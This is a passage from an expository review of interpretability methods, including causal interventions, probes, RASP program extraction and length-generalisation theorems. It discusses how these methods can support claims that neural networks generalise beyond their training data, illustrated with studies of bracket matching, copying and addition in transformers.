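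There are 1,000 possible inputs here, so a complete test of S takes a million pairs. For larger networks, researchers test a sample and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network's output equals the algorithm's. A score needs a baseline, because some swaps change nothing. Two random inputs have the same value of a + b 6.7% of the time, so an accurate network would score 6.7% even if the swaps were made at a place it never uses. If the variable is yes or no equally often, the baseline is at least 50%.

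Geiger and colleagues also applied the method to networks trained on logical inference between sentences with several quantifiers (words such as "every" and "some"). A BERT-based network got 88% of the examples right, and its internals matched parts of a logical algorithm for the task. A simpler network got 46% right and showed no such structure. A partial match doesn't show how the network does the rest of the task, so it supports a weaker generalisation claim than a full match.

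### When a value is spread over several neurons

A network may not have a neuron that encodes only S. Suppose one neuron's activation is S + c and another's is S − c. Copying either activation from the source run also copies some of the source's c. Half the sum of the two activations is S and half their difference is c, so a researcher can convert to these coordinates, replace the base run's S with the source's, and convert back. In the example above, the base run gives activations of 6 and 0 and the source run gives 15 and 3. Replacing only S gives 12 and 6.

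Distributed alignment search finds such coordinates automatically. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe how it works:

1. Choose a layer and decide how many coordinates to set aside for each variable.
2. Rotate the layer's activations into new coordinates, swap the coordinates set aside for a variable between two runs, rotate back, and let the network finish.
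3. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust the rotation to reduce the mismatch. The network's own weights stay fixed.
4. After repeating this over many pairs, measure interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that played no part in the fitting.

This lets the method be used much more widely, but it also means a training procedure is now searching for a way to pass the test.

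### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention tests whether changing a variable produces the new output that the proposed algorithm would give. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a complementary test, in which researchers change everything that should not matter under the proposed algorithm and check whether the network performs as well as before.

Suppose the hypothesis is that one place in the network holds a + b, and that a and b affect the output only through it. For the input (1, 2, 3), the researcher can replace the activations at that place with those from any input whose first two numbers add up to 3, such as (3, 0, 8). Activations in parts of the network that the hypothesis calls irrelevant can be replaced with those from any input. The output should still be 6. The test works backwards from the output and makes as many of these random replacements as the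 hypothesis allows. Taking replacements from real runs keeps each part's activations within their usual range, whereas setting them to zero may not.

Redwood Research tested this on a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or not. A string is balanced if it satisfies the nested rule from the earlier bracket task. The first hypothesis was that two attention heads compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets, while a third checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero. A revised version added that the first two heads check whether the string starts with an opening bracket. The most detailed version also specified how earlier parts of the network supply this information.

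| Version tested on random strings | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 0.0003 | 100% | 99.99% |
| First hypothesis | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| With the first-bracket check | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Most detailed hypothesis | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Outputs shuffled among inputs | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

"Loss recovered" places each loss on a scale from the shuffled network (0%) to the original one (100%). These percentages make the hypotheses look better than they should. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.57, or 87% recovered. That is almost the same as the first hypothesis and well above the most detailed one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the hypotheses, because scrubbing leaves the network's outputs very confident and this loss penalises confident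 mistakes heavily. All three hypotheses have higher accuracy than the 74% that comes from always answering "unbalanced". Still, the detailed account leaves out a substantial part of how the network works.

The 88% score also did not show that the first hypothesis had missed the first-bracket check. Causal scrubbing has difficulty telling a feature that the network uses from another that is highly correlated with it in the test data. This is a serious weakness for supporting an OOD claim, because a shift may break that correlation. Redwood Research acknowledges that the test cannot eliminate every incorrect hypothesis. The test checks whether a part of the network responds alike to inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis, but not how that part represents or computes the value.

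### Values that are present but unused

An easier way to look for an algorithm's variables is to use a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict a chosen quantity. Probes detect information but don't test whether the network uses it. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with an addition network they constructed. It computes three internal numbers (a + b, a + b + c, and c) and outputs the second. A probe can read a + b perfectly from the first number, but replacing that number with its value from another run never changes the output.

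Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found a similar mismatch in networks that learned their task by ordinary training. The input specifies a number N from 0 to 999, a base B from 2 to 30, and a digit position D, counted from zero at the right. The network has to give the digit of N at that position when N is written in base B. The formula is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, it gives ⌊15.94⌋ mod 16 = 15. Three ten-layer transformers averaged 99.83% accuracy on held-out combinations of number and base.

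The formula suggests an algorithm with several stages, and probes recovered a value from every stage. At the position where the network reads D, they recovered B^D almost perfectly (R² = 1.00, where 1 is a perfect prediction) and both N/B^D and its rounded value with an R² of 0.96. They recovered the answer near the end of the network (R² = 0.94). These results are consistent with the network working through the formula step by step.

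Darade and Thorat then replaced the information that the output positions receive from the D position with information from a second input, the donor. If this route carries N/B^D, a donor with a different N should change the answer, for example from 15 to 6 when N is 100 instead of 255. The networks kept the original answer every time the donor differed only in N or only in B. When the donor differed only in D, they gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. The route therefore carries the digit position, and the quotient that the probes found there does not reach the output by this route.

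In a wider search, Darade and Thorat found a set of attention connections that preserved 93.4% accuracy when they blocked the other candidate connections. In this circuit, the network carries N, B and D to the output positions mostly separately and combines them late. The researchers did not work out how the output positions combine these values, so the network might still compute some version of the formula there. Their results do rule out the narrower claim that the network forms its answer by passing the decoded intermediate values along this route. The probe results were therefore not good grounds for inferring that the network follows the formula and so would handle larger numbers.

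Some of the decodable structure did not come from training. Probes recovered several of the intermediate values from untrained networks with random weights, in some cases nearly as well as from trained ones. Running the same analysis on an untrained network is therefore a useful control, both for probes and for interchange interventions.

### A flexible alignment can do the work itself

In distributed alignment search, the alignment map is normally a rotation of a layer's activations. Causal abstraction itself does not require this, and there is evidence that networks store some information in more complicated ways. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens when the map can be any reversible function of the activations.

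They prove that, under some further assumptions, a perfect map then exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it. The inputs must be countable, such as finite strings of text. No two inputs may produce identical activations in any layer. Every layer must have activations that lead to each possible output. The network must also have enough room, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's variables.

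The rough reason is that every input produces distinct activations, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from them and calculate whatever variable the algorithm requires. After the swap, the map can produce activations that make the remaining layers give the required output, so the map, rather than the network, carries out the algorithm.

We therefore cannot tell from a perfect score with an unrestricted map whether a network has memorised the answers or learned a general solution. If a network has memorised all 1,000 sums in the three-number example and meets the theorem's assumptions, some map will still align it perfectly with (a + b) + c.

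Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. For example, "Ana and Ben found a pear. Ben gave it to" should continue with "Ana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Models with random weights cannot do this task at all, but with a flexible map their interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% at every size.

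On a different task, which asks whether two equality comparisons agree, flexible maps scored above 80% on an untrained network. But an algorithm that copies the first item before computing the answer stayed near 50% on that task, even with the flexible map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map's limited capacity.

There are two good ways to defend intervention tests. One is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% from the beginning. Linear maps therefore seem to reveal something about the network. But Sutter and colleagues could not find a formal justification for preferring them, and even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network did on the task itself. Linear maps would also miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly.

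The other reply is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to fit it. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a map fitted to some inputs will work on others. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for fitting and testing, their flexible map scored poorly. A map that has merely learned the right answers for particular names should fail this test, while one that locates a real variable should pass if the network represents that variable in the same way for the new names. A failure is ambiguous because the network may represent the new names differently.

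A result would therefore be convincing if the map were simple, scored much lower on an untrained copy of the network, and kept its accuracy on inputs from a different set. Few of these checks need much compute for small networks.

### Several explanations can pass

Restricting the map does not guarantee a unique explanation. According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that many algorithms can align with the same network.

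*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a small example of how this can happen. A network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and combines six components with exclusive-or (⊕), which gives 1 when exactly one of two values is 1. One component equals x₂, two equal x₁, two equal x₁ ⊕ x₂, and the last is always 0. The matching pairs cancel, so the output is always x₂. One circuit that explains this is the component equal to x₂ alone. Another combines one component equal to x₁ with one equal to x₁ ⊕ x₂, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. Both circuits reproduce the network on all four inputs, and neither does if any of its components is removed.

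The ambiguity doesn't affect a claim about only those four inputs, because both explanations predict the right output for all of them. It matters when a claim covers inputs for which the explanations predict different outputs.

This happens easily when an explanation leaves one of its steps unexamined. In the three-number example, the network could compute S by adding a and b, or it could look S up in a memorised table of the 100 possible pairs. Either way, the chosen place holds a + b, so every interchange intervention on S succeeds without showing how the network produced the sum. The difference matters for numbers above 9, where addition may still work but the table has no entries. To find out which method the network uses, researchers would have to divide that step into smaller ones and test those too, or run the network on larger numbers.

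### Simplified stand-ins on new inputs

Even a correct explanation usually describes a simplified version of the network. Researchers may keep only the few directions in which activations vary most, or treat attention as if it all went to one position. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether such simplified versions predict what the original network does on new kinds of input.

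Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to predict each next symbol in 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket and nesting up to ten levels deep. They scored the predictions of closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket. Predicting these brackets requires keeping track of the type of bracket that is still open. One out-of-distribution test used new patterns of opening and closing, and another used deeper nesting than the training strings.

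An attention head scores each available position by comparing its key, a list of numbers, with the current position's query, another list of numbers. These scores determine where the head attends. Friedman and colleagues made simplified versions of the second layer, either by reducing the keys and queries to a few dimensions or by giving all the attention to the highest-scoring position.

| Test strings | Original network | Keys and queries reduced | All attention to one position |
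|---|---|---|---|
| New strings with familiar patterns (ID) | Perfect accuracy | Nearly 100% agreement with the original, using four dimensions | Close match |
| New patterns | Nearly perfect accuracy | Considerably worse match | Close match |
| Deeper nesting | About 75% accuracy | Fails at some depths where the original succeeds, using eight dimensions | Slightly more accurate than the original |

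Someone relying on the reduced version would have underestimated how well the network generalises, while the single-position version would have led them to overestimate it, which is the more dangerous mistake when supporting a generalisation claim. In some of the deeper strings, the original network gave the correct bracket more attention than any other position but still answered wrongly, because it also gave too much attention elsewhere. The single-position version removed that error, even though it had matched the network on the new patterns, so a simplification that passes one OOD test may still fail another.

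Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer networks that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the networks on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go, simplifying one attention head at a time. The simplified versions agreed with the originals more often on Java than on the unseen languages. The worst case was a head that helps repeat names used earlier in the code. Among repeated names that the original predicted correctly, simplifying this head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on another language. They found no noticeable gap on Java code with deeper nesting, and a smaller gap for whitespace and keywords, which may depend more on nearby text. The networks in both experiments were small, and it is uncertain how large the gaps would be in modern language models.

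The unexplained remainder is the part of the network's computation that a simplification leaves out. It can have almost no effect on in-distribution (ID) inputs and a large effect on other inputs, so a proof has to allow for its worst possible effect. Fitting the simplified version to more ID data doesn't solve this problem, because that data may contain no inputs on which the remainder matters.

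### The inputs that a passed test covers

If researchers test a random sample of pairs and find no failures, they can bound the failure rate as they would for ordinary test accuracy. The bound applies only to pairs drawn in the same way, and the sample must exclude any pairs used to fit the alignment.

For networks with continuous inputs, such as images, testing a sample can miss disagreements even right next to the tested inputs. Hadad and colleagues report that tiny changes to an image can make a circuit disagree with its network, although the two agreed on the original image. They instead join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use verification software to bound the difference between the two outputs. A successful check guarantees that the outputs differ by at most δ for every input within a distance ε of the chosen images. This is much stronger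 than testing a sample, but it covers only those small regions and doesn't show that either the circuit or the network is correct.

Intervention tests have an advantage over accuracy tests when an algorithm consists of steps. Suppose a network adds ten digits by keeping a running total. There are 10 billion possible lists, but the nine additions involve only 4,140 cases, because the total has at most 9k + 1 possible values before the k-th addition and the next digit has 10. Researchers can check each case by swapping a total from one run into another, including combinations of total and digit that never occur in the training data. If every case works, the network will be right on all 10 billion lists, including those from a distribution very different from the training one.

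This argument requires every step to work exactly. Each total must depend only on the digits so far, and earlier digits must affect the output only through the totals. High average scores are not enough. If each of the nine additions independently succeeds 99% of the time, and a later error never corrects an earlier one, the final answer is right only about 91% of the time. The network must also use the same mechanism on the new lists. Some of Li and colleagues' bracket networks used the first-symbol rule only on OOD strings, so no intervention on ID strings would have revealed it. Researchers can look for such a change by repeating the interventions with OOD inputs as bases and sources, and by checking whether an ablation affects ID and OOD inputs differently.

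Even with all 4,140 cases checked, the argument does not extend to a list of eleven digits, because that would require a tenth addition, which the network has not performed in any test.

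## Extracting short programs to explain success on longer inputs

Length generalisation is success on sequences longer than any in the training data, such as summing a list of eleven digits after training on lists of at most ten. Claims of length generalisation are the clearest OOD claims, because the training lengths and the claimed lengths are plain numbers, and many tasks have an exact answer at every length.

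Success on longer inputs varies widely between tasks. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) reports that models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters, which Nogueira and colleagues trained in 2021 to add 15-digit numbers, could not add 20-digit numbers. By contrast, in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to count from one given number to another on sequences of length up to 50, and it was almost perfect at length 100.

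A transformer applies the same weights at every position so, leaving aside any information about position, it can process a sequence of any length. If those weights carry out a procedure that does not depend on length, success on short sequences carries over to long ones.

### Programs that a transformer can run

RASP is a programming language that Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021 to describe such procedures. Its main operations mirror the parts of a transformer:

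- **Select** chooses, for each position, which positions to read from.
- **Aggregate** averages the values at the chosen positions. Together with select, it does the work of an attention head.
- An **element-wise operation** applies a function at each position separately, as the neuron layers do.

A RASP program has no loops, just as a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

To name the more common letter in "aabab", the program represents each "a" as (1, 0) and each "b" as (0, 1). The last position selects all five positions and averages them, which gives (0.6, 0.4). The first number is larger, so the answer is "a". For a string of any length, the two averages are the shares of "a" and "b", and the more common letter has the larger share, so the same few lines also work on a string of 1,000 letters.

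A network could also learn a separate weight for each position, add the weights of all the "a"s, subtract the weights of all the "b"s, and answer "a" if the total is positive. Training on strings of up to 50 letters can set the first 50 weights to 1, which makes the network's answers identical to the averaging program's up to that length, but it doesn't determine the later weights. Suppose weights 51 to 60 happen to be −1. If a string has 28 "a"s and 22 "b"s followed by ten more "a"s, the total is 6 − 10 = −4, so the network answers "b" even though 38 of the 60 letters are "a".

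Experimenters usually avoid this simplest failure by starting each training sequence at a random position, so training adjusts the embedding of every position even though no single sequence covers the whole range.

### The short-program conjecture

Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs when three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to do the task at every length. A simple program for the task must exist in RASP-L, their version of RASP, which restricts how programs use positions. The training data must also be diverse enough that no shorter program fits it but fails on other inputs. For example, suppose the task is to output the most common letter in a string, and every training string starts with that letter. A program that copies the first letter would then fit the data as well as one that finds the most common letter,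 and it would be shorter.

The idea behind the conjecture is that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. Zhou and colleagues found that transformers generalised to longer inputs on the tasks for which the researchers could write a short program, and not on the others. They also redesigned the input and output formats for addition and parity (whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s) so that short programs existed, and the networks then generalised well.

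Zhou and colleagues call the conjecture phenomenological because it predicts which tasks a model will succeed on without claiming that the trained weights carry out the program. They also expected accuracy to decline somewhat at longer lengths. They classed a task as hard when they could not find a short program for it, but one may still exist.

### What the theorems assume

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, turned part of the conjecture into a theorem. They used C-RASP, a fully defined variant of RASP that compares counts. In C-RASP, the majority program is #a > #b, where # means the number seen so far. Yang and colleagues give a program for brackets nested up to four deep, which checks that the number of opening brackets minus closing brackets stays between 0 and 4 at every position and is 0 at the end.

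The theorem concerns an idealised learner, which works as follows:

1. For a maximum length n, consider all transformers that give exactly the right output on every input of length up to n/2.
2. Choose one that is almost as simple as possible. The measure of simplicity counts layers and heads, the size and precision of the weights, and any attention that depends on position alone.
3. Repeat this for larger and larger n.

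If a C-RASP program computes the target function, then once n is large enough, every transformer chosen in this way is correct on all inputs up to length n, which is twice its training length. The program may use position only in simple ways, such as looking at the previous symbol or at every third symbol. The proof relies on the limit on complexity, which leaves only finitely many possible algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, so once the training inputs are long enough to include all those mistakes, only correct algorithms remain.

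Ordinary training does not satisfy these assumptions. It uses a sample of the short inputs instead of all of them, and it adjusts weights step by step without any guarantee of finding the simplest fit. The theorem also does not specify how long the training inputs must be.

Huang, Yang and colleagues also proved that some tasks have no such program, including parity, addition, and copying strings with repeated symbols. The argument for copying gives Alice the first half of the input and Bob the second. For any transformer covered by the theorem, Alice can send Bob a message of about C log N bits, where N is the length of her half and C is a constant, that lets him work out everything the network computes in his half. But an arbitrary string of N bits takes N bits to describe, so for large N the message is too short for Bob to copy the string.

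They trained networks on inputs of length up to 50 and tested them on lengths from 101 to 150. Of 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules), they found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that the other four had none. The networks generalised on the 13 and failed on the four. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same pattern for networks trained on lengths up to 200 and tested on lengths up to 500. The existence of a C-RASP program is therefore a good predictor of whether networks will generalise to longer inputs on a task, even though real training departs from the theorem's assumptions.

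### How long the training inputs must be

In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) derived the first explicit training lengths sufficient for one- and two-layer transformers to generalise to longer inputs. They show that a short string can often stand in for a long one. For example, "aabab" repeated 200 times has the same proportions of "a" and "b" as a single copy, so a network that uses only these proportions gives the same output for both. If the trained network and a correct one agree on all short strings, they must also agree, at least approximately, on the long strings that the short ones stand in for.

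For one-layer networks, the required length is at most proportional to the larger of 2^(p/γ) and

L²Δ⁷S⁶τ²/ε².

Here p is the number of bits of precision, γ is the smallest gap between different attention scores, L measures the size of the weights, S is the number of possible tokens, Δ and τ describe how the network uses position, and ε is the tolerated error. The formula indicates what makes a task harder, but the lengths it gives are far too large to use directly. With 150 tokens, S⁶ alone is about 11 trillion. In Izzo and colleagues' experiments, errors on longer strings levelled off, at a lower value when the training strings were longer.

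For deeper C-RASP programs, Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length from a limit on program size, even when the programs have only two nested levels of counting. Such an algorithm could also determine whether any given polynomial equation has whole-number solutions, which no algorithm can do. A sufficient length still exists for every size limit, and it is easy to calculate for some simple programs, including majority.

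The situation is better for networks that round every value to a fixed precision, as real computers do. Yang and colleagues prove that the required length is then at most exponential in the program's size, and that some programs need strings that long. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, calculate a length C for any two such networks without position embeddings. If the two networks agree on every string up to length C, they agree on all strings.

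The proof treats the two networks as a single machine that reads one symbol at a time and records whether their outputs have differed. The machine's internal state can change at most C times, and it never returns to a state it has left. If the networks' outputs differ on some long string, deleting the symbols that did not change the state leaves a string of at most C symbols on which the outputs still differ.

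This lemma holds however the networks were trained, so it could support a claim about one particular network. But it requires a second network that is known to be correct and a check of every string up to C. Any general formula for C must also grow at least in proportion to the number of values that the precision allows, which is about 65,000 for 16-bit numbers. These results don't cover majority voting, because any fixed precision rounds away a one-letter lead in a long enough string. With 501 "a"s and 500 "b"s, for example, the shares differ by only 0.001.

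Henry and colleagues extend the result to random samples and bound the average error at every greater length. The bound assumes that the learner fits the sample perfectly and that the strings are uniformly random. Longer training strings can reduce the number of samples required. With two letters and C = 20, training on strings of up to 20 letters requires about a million times as many samples as a certain baseline, because a random 20-letter string has only a one-in-a-million chance of going through all 20 changes. Training on strings of up to 40 letters requires 1.8 times the baseline.

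### Turning a trained network into a program

The theorems mostly describe which tasks an idealised learner would generalise on, but an actual network might solve the same task differently. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to extract the program from the network itself.

The main obstacle is layer normalisation, which divides the activations at each position by a measure of their spread. This divisor depends on everything the network has computed at that position, so it mixes the parts of the computation together. The method replaces the divisor with a fixed number, which lets it write the network's internal values as a sum of terms and trace each term back along one path through the network. It then produces a program in D-RASP, a dialect that uses the same weighted averages as real attention.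 Huang, Bakalova and colleagues prove that the program gives exactly the same outputs as the network, provided that fixing the divisors changes nothing.

The first program has 56 lines for a network with one layer and four heads, and 16,201,616 lines for one with four layers and four heads. It grows this quickly because each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, and the select operations compare variables in pairs.

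The method then shortens the program using causal tests. It replaces connections with learned constants and keeps the replacements that barely change the network's outputs. It removes large groups of connections first to avoid writing out the full program. Where possible, it also replaces the remaining matrices and functions with simple primitives, such as "select the previous position" or "select positions holding the same token".

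Huang, Bakalova and colleagues count a program as faithful if it matches the network on at least 90% of random inputs of length up to 150. The two match on an input only if they agree at every position scored in training. Both networks above had learned to find the most frequent letter in a string, and both programs shrank to three lines that follow the procedure worked through for "aabab": average the tokens to get each letter's share, turn the shares into scores, and output the letter with the highest score.

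### What the programs do

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained small transformers, with up to four layers, on inputs of length up to 50 and tested them on lengths up to 150. Networks for eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks generalised to the longer inputs, and the method extracted a short program for each of the eight. The method failed on the best networks for the other three tasks: parity, addition, and copying with repeated symbols. These three are a weak comparison, because accuracy on the training lengths was only 93.9% for the parity network and 50% for the addition network.

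Five tasks allow a better comparison, because on each of them two networks were 100% accurate up to length 50 but only one generalised to longer inputs. The table gives their accuracy on lengths from 101 to 150.

| Task | Network that the method failed on | Network that it decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0% | 99.3% |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 0% | 99.1% |
| Reversing, no repeated tokens | 0% | 99.2% |
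| Copying, no repeated pairs of tokens | 0% | 99.7% |
| Three interleaved majority votes | 19.5% | 97.9% |

The program for copying without repeats first labels each position with the token before it, then looks for the position whose label equals the current token. To copy "14 23 6 9", the network has to output 23 after writing 14. The 23 in the input has the label 14, so the program finds it and outputs it. The length of the list makes no difference, but a repeated 14 would give two matching positions, which explains why copying with repeats is harder.

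The sorting program attends to the smallest number larger than the current one. The counting program uses a table that turns 12 into 13, 13 into 14, and so on. That table works for longer sequences of numbers in the vocabulary, but it has no entry for a number outside it.

For brackets nested up to four deep, the program averages over the string so far, including a marker at the start, to get each symbol's share. The marker occurs exactly once, so its share equals that of a single bracket. Another opening bracket is allowed if the share of opening brackets exceeds the share of closing brackets by less than four times the marker's share. The network can therefore compare counts even though attention only computes averages.

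The results for the 17 formal languages were less clear-cut. Networks generalised on 14 of them, and the method extracted programs for nine of those 14. It failed on all three languages where the networks did not generalise.

### Whether a failure to decompile is informative

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues interpret their results as the most direct evidence so far that transformers which generalise to longer inputs often carry out simple RASP programs. The successful extractions support this well. The failures are harder to interpret. The method nearly always fails because fixing the divisors in layer normalisation changes too many of the network's outputs, but a network that needs variable divisors might still follow a simple rule.

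The bracket languages suggest that this does happen. The method worked for maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12 but failed for depth 3, even though the depth 3 network was 100% accurate at every length tested. It seems unlikely that depth 3 requires a fundamentally different algorithm. The copying network suggests it too. Late in training, it was 99.9% accurate up to length 50 and 81% accurate from 101 to 150, but the method worked only on the finished network.

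However, when Huang, Bakalova and colleagues kept ordinary layer normalisation and only removed connections, most of the networks on which the method had failed still needed a large share of their connections to reach a 90% match. This suggests that these networks' computations are indeed more tangled, at least as measured by this kind of pruning.

In another case, the failure to decompile may have revealed a weakness that the accuracy test didn't detect. One language requires the last symbol other than 2 to be a 0, so the network has to remember a symbol across any number of 2s. No C-RASP program can do this, and Huang, Yang and colleagues had found that networks failed to generalise on it. In the later experiments, a network scored 100% at every length, but the method could not decompile it. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues suggest that their test may have lacked hard cases. Decompilation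 failed in the same way for depth 3, so we can't tell from the failure alone whether the network has a hidden weakness or the method is limited.

### From the program to the network

Even when a short program exists for a task, a given network may not have learned that program. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in their random seeds. They counted a network as generalising if it was more than 90% accurate on inputs of length 101 to 150.

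| Task | Generalised (of 10) | Decompiled (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 |
| Majority of bits | 10 | 10 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 |
| Reversing, no repeated tokens | 8 | 9 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs of tokens | 10 | 7 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majority votes | 0 | 2 |

Only one of the ten counting networks generalised, although the task has a short program and networks of this design can learn it. Someone who relied on the conjecture alone would have wrongly expected the other nine to generalise.

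Extracting a program from the particular network is stronger evidence, but at least three of the decompiled networks did not generalise (two on the interleaved votes and at least one on reversing). The 90% threshold allows this. For example, if input lengths are spread evenly up to 150 and the program is always right, a network that is perfect up to length 100 and wrong on 30% of longer inputs would still match the program on 90% of all inputs.

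The match also covers only the lengths used to measure it. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues pruned and tested their programs on lengths up to 150, which included the lengths used for the OOD test, so they did not predict success there from short inputs alone. In a separate experiment, they took six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate up to length 50 but at most 51% accurate from 101 to 150, and required a match only up to length 50. The method then worked on three of the six. On longer inputs, layer normalisation became important in these networks, and the simplified versions no longer matched them. Friedman and colleagues had found a similar mismatch when they tested simplified networks on new kinds of input.

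Claims about inputs longer than 150 face further problems. The program can run on a string of any length, but these networks have a limited number of position embeddings, so they cannot accept arbitrarily long inputs. Even a network without that limit might fail, because some of the programs depend on differences that shrink as the input grows. In the bracket program, the marker's share is about 0.007 at length 150 and 0.0001 at length 10,000, so the neuron layer has to make finer distinctions. The network's accuracy fell from 100% at lengths up to 100 to 98.3% at lengths from 101 to 150, although it isn't clear that the shrinking differences were the reason.

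The method has so far been limited to small transformers with GPT-2's position embeddings, each trained on a single task. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple program, because its training data are so varied. But parts of one might be written this way, since other researchers have found the two-step copying mechanism in real language models.

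## When a language model combines many partial rules

The networks in the previous sections were mostly small, and each learned a single task. A general-purpose language model picks up arithmetic while learning to predict all kinds of text. Researchers who look inside one usually find many partial rules operating at once instead of a textbook algorithm. Whether such a model generalises depends on whether its rules together give the right answer on every input the claim covers.

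### How one model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "36+59=". They trained a replacement model that imitates Haiku's neuron layers using 30 million features, artificial units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they then graphed which features influenced one another and the output.

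The graph for this sum has two main paths. On one, features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate what amounts to an entry in an addition table, which leads to "the sum ends in 5". The model outputs 95, which is consistent with both.

Neither path is enough alone, because the estimate is off by 3 and the last digit fits 85, 95, 105 and many other numbers. Suppose the paths combine by picking the number ending in 5 that is closest to the estimate. The answer is then right whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, but an estimate of 89 would give 85. Two partial rules could therefore solve two-digit addition in general, without any carrying, provided that the table has all 100 entries and the estimate is never off by 5 or more. This scheme would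 not work for long numbers, because the estimate would have to be too precise. An error of 5 is about 3% of a sum near 150, but less than one part in a hundred million of a ten-digit sum.

Since the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues also intervened on the original. They had the model predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal. The correct year is 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded, and the table entry for 6 and 9 was active here too. When they replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model uses the entry to produce the last digit. The entry for 6 and 9 was also active in a list of astronomical measurements, where the model had to work out when an observation ended, so the model reuses this rule well outside ordinary sums.

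Lindsey and colleagues don't report what share of additions these paths explain. They say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases it captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The model's own account can't fill this gap, because it doesn't match the graph. When the model was asked how it got 95, its output described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

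### Two descriptions of the same models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three models with six to eight billion parameters (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B) compute all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent each number by its position on several circles and along a line, which together they call a generalised helix. A number's position on the circle with period 10, for example, depends only on its last digit, so 6, 16 and 26 share a position.

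| Circle | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Period 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Period 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Period 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

Adding the two numbers' positions around each circle gives the position of 95 on that circle. But 195, which is also a possible sum (97 + 98), has the same position as 95 on every circle, so the models also need the line or some other information about size. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models rotate these circles as in the Clock algorithm for modular addition.

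To test this, they gave GPT-J an addition problem and replaced its activations for the first number with a helix fitted to a different number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the answer for the new number by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the model's real activations for that number, so the helix produced about 86% of the effect. When they kept only 1% of the neurons and set the rest to their average values, the model could still complete 80% of the prompts. Replacing the kept neurons' inputs with fitted waves preserved roughly 75% of the performance. However, they could not isolate the step that turns the two numbers' helices into the helix of the sum, which is the step that would make the mechanism a Clock.

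Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about largely the same models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3). They located a circuit for arithmetic by replacing components' activations with those from other problems. The circuit kept 96% of the correct answer's normalised logit when everything outside it was set to average values. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers accounted for most of the remaining computation.

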